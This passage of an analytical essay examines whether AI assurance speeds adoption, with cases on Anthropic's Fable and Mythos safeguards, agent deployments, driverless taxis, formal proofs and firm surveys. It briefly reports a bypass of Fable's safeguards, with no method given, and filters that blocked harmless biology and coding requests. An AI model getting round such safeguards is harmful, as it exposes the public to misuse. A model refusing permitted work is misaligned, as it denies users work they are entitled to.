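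Developers can use measurements of reliability in the same way. Rabanser and colleagues expect their metrics to accelerate model development, since engineers need to know where agents fail to build more capable ones.

### Reporting effects on capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, propose that researchers who claim to have made a model safer should measure and report the change in both its safety and its general capability, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. They call an increase in capability that accompanies safety work a capabilities externality. They think capability has mixed effects on safety rather than being bad in itself, because a more capable model can avoid more accidents but also do more damage.

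An invented example shows why both figures matter. Suppose a model has 80% accuracy and detects 70% of the unusual inputs it should refer to a person. One method raises detection to 80% and leaves accuracy unchanged. A second raises detection to 82% and accuracy to 90%, but ordinary models with 90% accuracy already detect 82%. The second method has the better safety score but makes the model no safer than general progress would. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's image recognition results, some methods improved the detection of unusual inputs with little effect on accuracy, so at least some safety research can pass their test.

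They give examples of capability work that improves safety and of safety work that improves capability. Training on large amounts of general data to raise accuracy can also make models more robust. Work on truthfulness can raise accuracy, and training on people's preferences can make a model generally more capable because people prefer capable assistants. They advise researchers who want a clearer effect on safety to work on honesty or calibration instead of truthfulness as a whole, and to model lasting human values instead of preferences about particular tasks.

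The main objection is that capability and safety often cannot be separated. In the consistency example, both agents have 60% accuracy. A researcher could make the inconsistent agent succeed every time on three of the five tasks and fail every time on the other two, which would raise its consistency from 0.04 to 1 without changing its accuracy. Making it succeed every time on all five tasks would raise consistency by the same amount, but would also raise accuracy to 100%. Almost any customer would prefer the agent that succeeds on all five tasks, but a rule that favoured research with no effect on capability would favour the change that left accuracy at 60%. Whether research affects capability also depends on which tests count as measures of capability, since a customer may regard consistency itself as an ability that the system lacked.

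Hendrycks and Mazeika also suggest judging research by the ratio of its safety gain to its capability gain. This ratio is unstable when the capability gain is small. If a method improves detection by 10 points, its ratio is 100 if accuracy rises by 0.1 points and 20 if it rises by 0.5 points, and that 0.4-point difference in accuracy could easily be measurement error. Reporting the two changes separately avoids this problem, and is useful even when nobody knows which part of the research caused which change.

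The proposal has a larger gap for the question of diffusion, because research can increase the use of AI without changing any capability score. In the earlier checking example, the check made the AI worth using at a lower success rate, although the AI was no better. A report in the form that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend would record a safety gain and no capabilities externality. They consider the objection that safety work could create a false sense of security and lead companies to deploy models earlier. They reply that many companies in 2022 had no credible safety effort, though researchers should guard against the danger in future. But a company may also deploy a model earlier because a sound check has made it worth using. To detect that, researchers would have to measure how much people use the system before and after the check becomes available.

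## Deployed AI systems

Companies rarely publish how much people used an AI system before and after a new check became available, but the order of events can still be informative. If a developer, regulator or customer held a system back until it was safe enough, assurance probably affected when people could use it. If people adopted the system despite its well-known faults, they evidently did not need that assurance first.

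### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

Anthropic's most capable models are a clear case of a developer waiting for assurance, because the company announced its condition for release in advance. In April 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It would give access to organisations that maintain important software, such as Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Before releasing models this capable to everyone, it needed safeguards that would detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

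The rest of the sequence, all in 2026, was as follows:

| Date | What people could use | Change in safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview, for about 50 organisations | Approved partners only |
| Mid-April | Opus 4.7, a less capable model, for everyone | First trial of new cybersecurity safeguards |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview, for about 150 more organisations | Still approved partners only |
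| 9 June | Fable 5 for everyone, Mythos 5 for approved partners | Fable 5 has broad cybersecurity and biology safeguards |
| 12 June | Neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 | US export controls after a reported way around the safeguards |
| 1 July | Fable 5 for everyone, Mythos 5 for some US organisations | New safeguard against the reported method |
| 7 August | No change | About 85% fewer biology requests diverted from Fable 5 |
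| 1 September | Fable 5.1 for everyone, Mythos 5.1 for approved organisations | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 for everyone, Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations | Same division between the two versions |

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. In Fable, smaller AI systems called classifiers screen requests for risk, and a less capable model answers the ones they flag. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at the June launch, and in the other sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered existing safeguards insufficient for such a model.

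Anthropic also acted as though safeguards were the obstacle. It tried them first on Opus 4.7, where a failure would do less harm, and said the results would help it work towards a broad release of more capable models. In the month before the June launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

All this is the company's own account, and the limited release in April has another possible explanation. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports that some sceptics thought Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve more customers. Anthropic said its only motive was safety. The June launch does not show which explanation is right, because safeguards and capacity could both have improved by then. Capacity certainly limited use after the launch. Anthropic planned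 to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge for it separately until the company could meet demand.

### What Anthropic would have released without safeguards

At launch, Anthropic's Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions, including harmless ones, because the company had not yet developed a more precise filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". This estimate compares an early release with a crude filter to a later release with a good one, so it does not show what would have happened if nobody had developed a filter.

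In that case, Anthropic could have kept the model for approved organisations, trained it to be worse at dangerous tasks, or offered the public only its less capable Opus models. It had experimented with reducing cybersecurity skills when it trained Opus 4.7. It could also have released the full model without protections, as a firm would in Catalini and colleagues' model if others bore most of the harm. Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold Mythos Preview suggests that it would not have done this, though a competitor might have.

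Having only Opus would have mattered more for some kinds of work than for others. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the November model scored 49.1% on a difficult coding test, against 45.5% for Opus 5.5, and 41.3% on a set of remote work projects, against 21.3%. Opus was slightly ahead on one comparison of office work, and Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work. With the safeguards, the public therefore got a model that was much better for some demanding projects and similar for many ordinary tasks.

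Without safeguards, Anthropic might have withheld Opus 5.5 from the public or released it in a weaker form. With its safeguards off, the model scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic restricts to approved organisations. As ordinary models become capable of dangerous work, a developer that insists on safeguards needs them for more of its products, so research on safeguards becomes more valuable to the developer's customers.

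Safeguards also reduce what people can do with a released model. On a command-line coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while the same model with Mythos's looser safeguards scored 60.9%. The loss is far greater for some professionals. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the filters at launch as apparently quite sensitive and potentially frustrating.

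Research on more precise filters can recover some of these uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people ask biology questions and ten of them intend harm. A filter that diverts every question to a weaker model stops all ten, but the other 9,990 people also get a weaker answer. If a better filter still stops the ten but diverts 85% fewer harmless questions, about 8,500 more people get the stronger model's answer. The crude filter was enough for a general release, and later research made the released model useful to more people.

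The 85% in this example matches the fall in biology diversions that Anthropic reported in August. The company said then that the new filter would still generally catch harmful requests. The 60% fall in cybersecurity interventions in September is less clearly a gain in precision, because Anthropic had also decided to let Fable users search for software flaws, which it had previously blocked, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Some of the extra use therefore came from that decision, which may or may not have rested on better safeguards.

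In one case, assurance research removed a barrier to adoption that earlier monitoring for misuse had created. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could detect attacks spread across many requests, but some businesses have policies against such storage. With advice from more than 100 customers, Anthropic developed a system that runs the monitoring on data the customer stores.

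### A bypass and a suspension

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. Fable returned on 1 July.

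An outside authority stopped a product already on sale, which is better evidence than the launch that assurance can decide whether people have access to a system. It also shows that such a decision may depend little on the actual danger. Anthropic tested several less capable models that were already available and found that they could do everything Fable had done in the Amazon report. By Anthropic's account, US government researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. When users regained access, the product was slightly less convenient because the new classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often.

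Anthropic blames part of the confusion on the lack of a common way to judge how serious a bypass is. It has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The current proposal scores a bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could discover it. If officials had trusted such a scale in June, they might have left Fable on sale while Anthropic fixed the fault. A way to measure failures may therefore keep a system in use even if measuring them doesn't prevent any.

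The Fable launch does not exactly fit any of the three routes from assurance to diffusion. Its safeguards reduce the harm that a small number of users could do to the public. They do not make Fable's answers easier for a programmer to check, and they did not come from training it to do the programmer's job better. The programmer gains access because the developer, and now the government, will allow a general release only with these safeguards in place. Assurance against severe failures can thus speed adoption among people who face no such danger from their own use, provided that somebody has the power and the will to withhold the system.

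### How firms use AI agents

Most firms that deploy AI agents can already buy a capable model and have to decide how much work to trust it with. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had built agents for real users and surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 systems in production or pilot use. The agents' work included preparing insurance approvals for clinics, helping sales staff and investigating faults in online services.

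These firms had adopted agents without waiting for them to become reliable, but they limited how much the agents did on their own. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, an agent has a 77% chance of completing five steps without an error and a 60% chance of completing ten. Stopping an agent early leaves fewer mistakes to fix but requires more human work.

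Firms also arranged the work so that a mistake would do little damage. One team's agent could read the company's systems and report faults but could not change anything. Others let agents write code only in a separate test environment, where the code had to pass automatic checks before reaching customers. Sixteen of the 20 teams laid out the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan its own. About half of the surveyed systems served the firm's own employees, and interviewees said they often started with internal users because staff could catch errors before customers saw them.

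People did most of the checking. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluated their agents, 74% relied on human review and 52% used another AI model as a judge. In the interviews, every team that used an AI judge also used people. Two of these teams had the judge rate its confidence in each answer, sent low-confidence answers to experts, and checked a random sample of the rest. The earlier insurance clerk example has the same arrangement, in which the random sample can catch wrong answers that the judge rated with high confidence.

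Pan and colleagues conclude that firms achieve reliability more through the design of the whole system than through better models or training methods. Most of this design work is co-invention, because each firm has to fit it to its own procedures. This suggests that new assurance research would do more to increase how much firms delegate to agents than how many firms use them. For instance, a method that identified doubtful answers more accurately could let a firm review one answer in ten instead of all of them.

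The coding teams offer a hint that this would happen. Programmers can quickly check an agent's code by compiling it and running tests, whereas a mistake by an AI agent working in insurance may surface only when a claim is refused. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without a fixed plan. That team worked on software infrastructure and confined the agent to a test environment with rigorous automatic checks. One team is very little evidence, and a software team may also have known better how to supervise an agent.

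Some teams kept an old model running beside a more capable new one because they had tailored their instructions and tests to the old model's behavior, and the new one broke the process. Better tests of how a new model differs from the old one could speed up such upgrades, although the study does not measure this.

The study did not include firms that considered agents and rejected them, so it cannot show how many deployments unreliability prevented. Pan and colleagues found many of their respondents through agent conferences, an online course and their own professional networks, which probably favoured enthusiasts. They finished collecting data in November 2025, and firms may have given agents more autonomy since then. Anthropic now describes Fable 5.2 as able to work on a problem for days and direct more than a thousand subordinate agents, but that description does not show how much autonomy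 customers give it.

### Driverless taxis

A passenger in a driverless taxi cannot review the car's decisions before they take effect, and other people on the road never agreed to rely on them. Regulators therefore have much more influence over driverless taxis than over chatbots. In California, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run cars without drivers and from the Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides. In August 2023 the commission allowed Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Cruise, owned by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

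On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise soon stopped its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors ended its funding for the taxis in December 2024.

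Waymo continued to operate in the same city under the same regulators. The two companies are therefore a better comparison than most, because differences in local law or public taste cannot explain why Cruise stopped and Waymo did not. But the suspension concerned Cruise's candour as well as its engineering. Regulators cannot inspect every part of a car's software, so they depend on the company's evidence, and they had lost confidence in Cruise's. Research on crash detection might have kept the car from moving again, but test results would not have helped much once officials doubted the company supplying them.

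In a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo's own researchers compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The company's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, and it reported more than 400,000 a week in February 2026.

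Waymo also bought more cars, entered more cities and raised billions of dollars in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from its safety record. The record probably mattered most to regulators, who could block the expansion, and investors, who could pay for it. Passengers may have cared more about price, waiting times and how the ride felt. Waymo's service also grew despite some persistent faults. Late in 2025 it recalled its software after its cars in Austin repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, but the taxis kept running while it worked on the problem.

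Deploying driverless cars also produces evidence of their safety. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do better, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death, and Waymo's study covered less than a fifth of that distance. Simulation and data on less serious crashes can provide earlier evidence, but some of the evidence has to come from cars already carrying passengers. Waymo therefore expands in stages, usually starting with a specialist behind the wheel, then carrying employees, and then the public. It must repeat some of these stages in each new city.

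### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, assurance can come close to certainty. A person or an AI model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from earlier steps and the accepted axioms. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claimed result, but that is usually far less work than following the whole argument.

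On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Xena Project (2026), a group that promotes formal proof, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of them came with computer-checkable proof code. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A complete formal proof of the right statement cannot contain a sign error, but the prose accompanying it can.

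Formal checking could save experts a great deal of time in a case like this. Suppose an expert needs 20 hours to check a proof by reading it and two hours to check that a formal statement matches the claim. Reading all 722 proofs would take 14,440 hours. If 325 (45%) had complete formal proofs, the total would fall to 8,590 hours. The checking times are invented, and the real saving depends on how many of the formal proofs were complete and how hard the definitions were to inspect.

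Mathematicians have often accepted results without formal verification. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a referee found a gap, and Wiles repaired it with Richard Taylor the following year. Other mathematicians accepted the proof because specialists had read it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's models formalised the proof in 30 hours. This added certainty to a theorem that mathematicians had already been using for three decades.

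The Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, is a better case for formal checking. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of it. Hales then led a project that finished formalising the proof in 2014. A journal had already published the original proof in 2005, so even here publication did not require formal checking, but the formal proof removed a doubt that human readers could not.

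Formal checking probably speeds acceptance most when a proof is too long for people to check or when, as in October, too many proofs arrive at once. It helps less when the result is a counterexample that anyone can verify by calculation. It also shows only that a result is true. Mathematicians who want to build on the result still need to understand why it is true, and a long formal proof can be very hard to learn from.

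We cannot yet tell from the 722 manuscripts how much time the proof code saved. The problems whose solutions came with code may have been in fields where Lean already had the necessary definitions, or may have had simpler proofs, and experts might have accepted those solutions sooner even without the code. The Fermat result also suggests that assurance in mathematics increasingly comes from the models' own capability. A model that can write formal proofs quickly can often settle doubts about its own arguments. The training on verifiable rewards described earlier makes it better both at producing arguments and at formally proving them.

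### Chatbots and coding assistants

The most widely used AI systems spread while people knew they were unreliable, so this kind of adoption did not require strong assurance. ChatGPT invented facts and references from its release in November 2022, yet OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users of the company's products. Coding assistants also became common among programmers, though DORA's survey found that many had little trust in the output.

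The economic models predict this for work in which users can easily review the output and discard mistakes. But someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine or a tenancy agreement may be unable to recognise a wrong answer. Some of the billion users therefore probably rely on AI without verifying its answers, as in the model of Catalini and colleagues.

Chatbots had benefited from some assurance work, including the training on human feedback described earlier. Their success shows that modest reliability was enough for casual use, but it does not show how widely they would have spread if they had been less reliable.

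Coding assistants had even more assurance, because programmers' existing tests and code reviews also catch mistakes made by AI. The software industry may have adopted AI quickly partly because it was already the best equipped to check AI's work. If so, coding assistants are a poor example of adoption without assurance, and fields such as law and management would have to build comparable checks before AI spread through them in the same way.

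User counts do not distinguish between trying a technology and depending on it. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to suggest a title and a lawyer who lets it file documents that no one has read each count as one user. Assurance could therefore lead more lawyers to delegate filing without changing the number of users.

### What a useful comparison would look like

In each of these cases, something else changed along with assurance. Anthropic's safeguards improved while its computing capacity grew and its prices fell. Waymo's record lengthened while its fleet expanded. Chatbots became more reliable while they also became more capable, cheaper and better known. The cases are also a biased selection, because little record exists of systems that never went on sale because they lacked assurance. To learn how much assurance itself contributed, a researcher needs to know what similar people did at the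 same time without it.

Anthropic's August update comes close to isolating the effect of safeguards on use. It changed the biology safeguards of a model already on sale, so biology users gained something that other users did not. Suppose, with invented figures, that biology users' weekly requests to Fable rose from 100 to 150 over the following month, while those of similar users in chemistry, whose safeguards did not change, rose from 100 to 130. General growth would account for 30 of the extra requests and the new filter for about 20, provided that the two groups would otherwise have grown equally. The September release is much less useful because the company upgraded the model, cut costs for some users and adjusted its safeguards on the same day, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported.

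A randomized trial would be more convincing. Once a more precise filter had passed its safety tests, a developer could give it to a random half of its eligible customers a month before the rest. No one would face more danger than under a normal release, and the customers who waited would keep the current, stricter filter for another month. A firm could run a similar trial with agents by giving some departments a tool that flags doubtful answers while keeping the model, price and training the same for all. It should record how many steps each department lets the agent take and how much of the output people still review, as well as how many people log in.

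In mathematics, a group of experts could select AI proofs of similar length and difficulty from one field, choose at random which to formalise first, and then compare how long other mathematicians took to rely on each result. OpenAI's manuscripts provide plenty of material, but their authors would have to choose at random instead of formalising the easiest proofs first.

Such trials are not possible for the largest question about Fable, because no responsible developer would release a dangerous model without safeguards to see how many people used it. The nearest substitute is to compare developers. If companies with weak safeguards release equally capable models at about the same time as companies with strong ones, safeguards have more effect on which company's model people use than on when they can use one. If every developer waits for strong safeguards, by choice or because governments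 require it, better safeguards make the technology available sooner for everyone. A trial of more precise filters would also reveal little about severe misuse, which is so rare that both groups would probably go a month without an incident, even if the filter had made one more likely.

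## Surveys of firms and users

Controlled comparisons are rare, but statistical agencies regularly ask firms why they do not use AI. Most firms without it say they do not need it or lack the skills. People and firms that already use AI complain about errors much more often, though most keep using it. Better reliability might therefore do more to extend existing use than to attract new firms, but the difference between users' and non-users' answers depends partly on whom the agencies asked and which answers they offered.

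### Firms that do not use AI

The largest survey is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which included extra questions about AI from November 2025 to February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses responded in that period, or roughly 10% of the sample. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at 17% to 20% between December and May.

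In its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), the U.S. Census Bureau asked businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months to choose their reasons from a list. The list includes cost, privacy, bias, law and several other reasons, but not errors. The nearest options are "AI is not a mature enough technology yet" and "Previous or current use of AI did not meet expectations". A manager who distrusts AI's accuracy could choose either of these, pick something else, or write in a reason.

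Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* gives the answers for North Carolina. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows that the state closely matches the country in current and planned AI use.

Europe has three comparable sources. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* gives figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. It comes from the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian chamber of commerce. *AI Adoption Research*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a telephone survey of 3,500 firms. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks firms what has prevented or delayed their adoption of AI in the past three months.

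| Place and date | Firms covered | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, November 2025 to February 2026 | Businesses not planning to use AI | Not applicable 63%, lack of knowledge 22%, privacy or security 22%, cost 7%, lack of skilled workers 6% |
| EU, 2025 | Firms with at least 10 workers that had considered AI but did not use it | Lack of expertise 70%, legal uncertainty 54%, not useful 18% |
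| UK, February to May 2025 | Firms with at least 5 employees | Lack of need and lack of skills were the most common |
| UK, June 2026 | Firms with at least 10 employees | No barrier 41%, cost 7% to 14% depending on size, lack of expertise about 18% among firms with 100 to 249 employees |

Euronews (2026) also lists data privacy among the main barriers in the EU. Unreliability is not a leading answer in any of these surveys. In North Carolina, only "not applicable" was a more common reason than lack of knowledge, so at most about 22% of the businesses called AI immature.

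Much of the apparent contradiction between the American and EU results could come from which firms each survey covers. Suppose 100 firms do not use AI. Eighty have never considered it because they see no use for it. The other 20 considered it, but 14 of them gave up because they lacked expertise. A survey of all 100 would find that 80% saw no need and 14% lacked expertise. A survey of only the 20 would find that 70% lacked expertise.

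The most common barriers to adopting AI also differ from the ones firms rate as most significant. In DSIT's survey, firms most often cited lack of need and lack of skills as reasons for not adopting AI. But among firms that faced a given barrier, ethical concerns were the most likely to be rated as significant (80%), followed by high costs (76%) and unclear regulation (72%).

### Firms that already use AI

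Many firms have adopted AI without depending on it. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports on a European Central Bank study of about 6,000 firms in 12 euro area countries. In 2025 about 70% of them used AI to some extent, but only 7% described their use as significant. The ONS found that 35% of UK firms with at least ten employees used AI in June 2026, but only 10% of those firms said they used it extensively.

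Businesses cite accuracy more often when the question is about depth of use. When YouGov asked UK businesses what was holding them back from fully embracing AI, 39% named accuracy or reliability. About two thirds of the businesses surveyed already used AI to some extent. YouGov also reported accuracy as a separate category, which the Census Bureau's list does not allow. It is therefore unclear how much of the higher figure comes from users' experience and how much from the available answers.

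DSIT's findings suggest that most firms deploy AI despite their concerns and have people check or contribute to its output. Data security and the accuracy of outputs were the most common challenges in deploying AI safely, but most firms said their concerns had not prevented or delayed deployment. Among firms using AI, 84% said a person had at least some input into its output or checked it, 67% said this work was significant, and only 2% said they did none.

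These firms resemble the middle user in the earlier checking example, for whom AI is worth using only if its work is checked. Cheaper checks would save them money immediately, but it is less certain that the firms would then give AI more work. Of these firms, 54% felt ready to expand their use of AI, compared with 34% of firms still planning to adopt it. The lower figure among the planners suggests that getting started is a separate difficulty that better checks might do little to solve.

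Firms expected more trouble with AI agents than with simpler tools. In DSIT's survey, 32% faced significant barriers to implementing agents, compared with 18% for tools that process or write text. Errors are one plausible reason, since a mistake early in an agent's work can spoil the rest, and teams often limit how many steps an agent takes alone. But agents were also newer in early 2025, and firms have to connect them to more of their systems.

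### People who use Claude

Unreliability was the most common concern in the largest study of individual users. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its Claude chatbot to be interviewed by Claude. Saffron Huang, who led the project, reports in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude also sorted their answers into categories, and an answer could belong to several.

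Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3% and loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. The category covers invented facts, false citations and cases where checking takes so much work that it defeats the purpose of using AI, so the figure cannot show whether people would benefit more from fewer errors or easier checks.

The interviewer asked how AI might develop in ways that went against what people wanted or valued, not what kept them from using it more, so the answers don't measure barriers to use. People raised 2.3 concerns on average, and unreliability was not the main concern for many who mentioned it. Concern about jobs was the best predictor of a negative view of AI.

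When Anthropic counted remarks from the whole interview, 37% of people said unreliability got in the way of good decisions, while 22% said AI helped them decide. About four fifths of those who complained had experienced the problem themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered unreliable answers, yet lawyers were also the most likely to say that AI had improved their decisions. People who rely on AI for difficult work have more opportunities to see it fail, so those who use it heavily and benefit from it can still complain often.

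The sample leaves out the people for whom errors mattered most, because anyone who found Claude unreliable and closed their account could not take part. Anthropic acknowledges that the participants had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. Anthropic also sells Claude, which gives it little reason to exaggerate a complaint about the product. But it loses little by reporting that customers want better models, since it regularly sells improved ones.

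Another 11.7% worried that AI was too restricted, for example by safeguards that block legitimate requests. Such safeguards are one kind of assurance, and more of them would make AI less useful to these people, as Fable's first biology filter did for researchers.

The wider public has different worries. In a separate survey of Americans, Anthropic gave respondents a list of 20 possible harms, and the most common concerns were job loss (64%), people losing the ability to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). The percentages can't be compared with those from the interviews, because ticking items on a list is easier than raising them unprompted. But they suggest that public opposition to AI would not disappear if its answers became more accurate.

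### Productivity after counting failures

Half of the Claude users mentioned saving time as a benefit, while nearly a fifth were wary of losing it, whether through checking or because employers came to expect more. An estimate of AI's effect on productivity should allow for the attempts that fail. Suppose a task takes h minutes by hand. An attempt with AI takes a minutes, including the instructions and the check, and succeeds with probability p. After a failure, the worker does the task by hand. The average time is a + (1 − p)h, so the share of time saved is

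p − a/h.

With invented figures, a failure rate of 30% has these effects:

| Time for an attempt with AI, compared with doing the task by hand | Time saved if AI never fails | Time saved if 30% of attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 70% | 30% | 0% |

Failures always subtract 30 percentage points here, which is three eighths of the gain in the top row and all of it in the bottom row. Unreliability is therefore most damaging where instructing the AI and checking its work already take up much of the time saved.

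One simple way to apply the same adjustment to a whole economy is to multiply the saving on each kind of task by that task's share of labour costs, then add up the results. If people used AI for tasks that made up 10% of labour costs, all of them like those in the top row, AI would save 8% of all labour if it never failed, and 5% after counting failures.

The formula can also be used to compare different kinds of assurance research. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 12 with AI, including 6 minutes of checking. At a failure rate of 30%, AI saves 50% of the time. Halving the failure rate would raise the saving to 65%, while halving the checking time would raise it to 55%. Perfect advance warning of which attempts would fail would raise it to 56%, because the worker would do those tasks by hand from the start.

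This calculation assumes that the worker catches every failure. A missed error can do far more harm than having to redo the task, so the true loss from unreliability may be larger. People also tend to give AI the tasks it does well, so applying the success rates observed in use to tasks people still do by hand would probably overestimate the gain.

### What firms' answers can show

Firms that answer "not applicable" may still have doubts about reliability. An accountant who believes that AI makes too many mistakes for tax returns might never consider using it and so call it irrelevant. In DSIT's follow-up interviews, many firms with no plans to use AI said that it was too new or not yet suited to their business, and some wanted it to become more established first. When DSIT asked firms what would reduce the barriers, their suggestions included tried-and-tested examples of AI's value. Better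 evidence of reliability might change some of these firms' minds. But others may be right that they have no use for AI. DSIT also found that distrust among non-users often came from not understanding how AI would work in their business.

The wording of survey questions also affects which respondents think AI is relevant to them. The Census Bureau used to ask about AI use in producing goods or services, and some respondents thought this did not describe their business. In late 2025 it began asking about AI use in any business function. Measured adoption then nearly doubled to 18%, according to *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, an article from the financial software company Ramp.

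Other common answers also overlap with reliability. Firms need expertise partly to recognise when AI is wrong, so better automatic checks could ease a skills shortage. Legal uncertainty may include doubt about who is liable for mistakes, which matters less if mistakes are rare. Official surveys may therefore understate the importance of reliability, but the published percentages don't show by how much.

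Not every firm that names accuracy as an obstacle would use more AI if accuracy improved. Suppose 39 firms in 100 name it, as in YouGov's survey, and 25 of those also face a privacy rule or a staff shortage that would stop them anyway. Solving the accuracy problem would then let only 14 use more AI. In the experiments on labels, people said they were more willing to use fictional AI systems that carried a label, so stated willingness can change without any change in reliability.

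Firms have become better at predicting whether they will use AI. TechInformed describes a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' forecasts of their AI use with their actual use six months later. Forecasts from the third quarter of 2023 implied that the number of users would rise by more than a quarter, but it rose by 14%. By the end of 2025, the forecast was almost exact. However, the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match later results in their industries.

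Surveys of managers can also miss some of the AI use at work. The ONS found that 55% of workers used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses used it. The two figures measure different things, but some of the gap probably comes from staff who use AI on their own initiative. DSIT interviewed the person responsible for technology in each firm and warns that its survey misses such use. Counting firms also gives a small shop the same weight as a large bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the 18% of US firms that used AI in a business function accounted for 32% of employment.

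The Census Bureau's records could provide a better test. The bureau contacts each business in its sample every 12 weeks for a year, according to Bonney and colleagues, so researchers could check whether businesses that called AI immature last winter have since begun to use it. Models have improved since then, so if immaturity was the real obstacle, those businesses should have adopted AI faster than businesses that named cost or privacy. The comparison would be imperfect, because a manager who calls AI immature may already have been following its progress and waiting to adopt it.

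## Faster adoption weighed against lower risk

If better reliability persuades some of these firms to adopt AI and existing users to rely on it more, research that makes each use safer also increases the number of uses. Total harm could rise or fall, depending on how much harm per use falls compared with how much use grows, and on which harms the research reduces.

### When total harm falls

Total harm is the amount of use multiplied by the average harm per use. If research cuts harm per use by a share x, and use grows by a share g as a result, the new total is (1 + g)(1 − x) times the old one. Total harm falls only if that product is below 1, which means

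g < x/(1 − x).

| Cut in harm per use | Growth in use that would cancel it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |
| 90% | 900% |

If harm per use is halved, use must more than double before total harm rises. Growth in use can easily cancel a modest improvement, but a 90% cut in harm per use would still reduce total harm if use grew eightfold.

Only the growth in AI use that the research causes should count against it. AI use is rising for many other reasons, and people who would have used the more dangerous version anyway are safer because of the research. People may also become less careful, which reduces x, the real cut in harm per use. Suppose an improvement halves harm per use, but users then check less, which raises harm per use by 20% from its new level. The real cut is then 40%, and use would have to grow by only 67% to cancel it, rather than 100%.

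The condition doesn't help when a product would not have gone on sale without the research, as may have been true of Anthropic's Fable. Use of such a product would otherwise have been zero, so any harm it does is additional, unless its customers would have used a more dangerous rival instead.

### Everyday and severe failures

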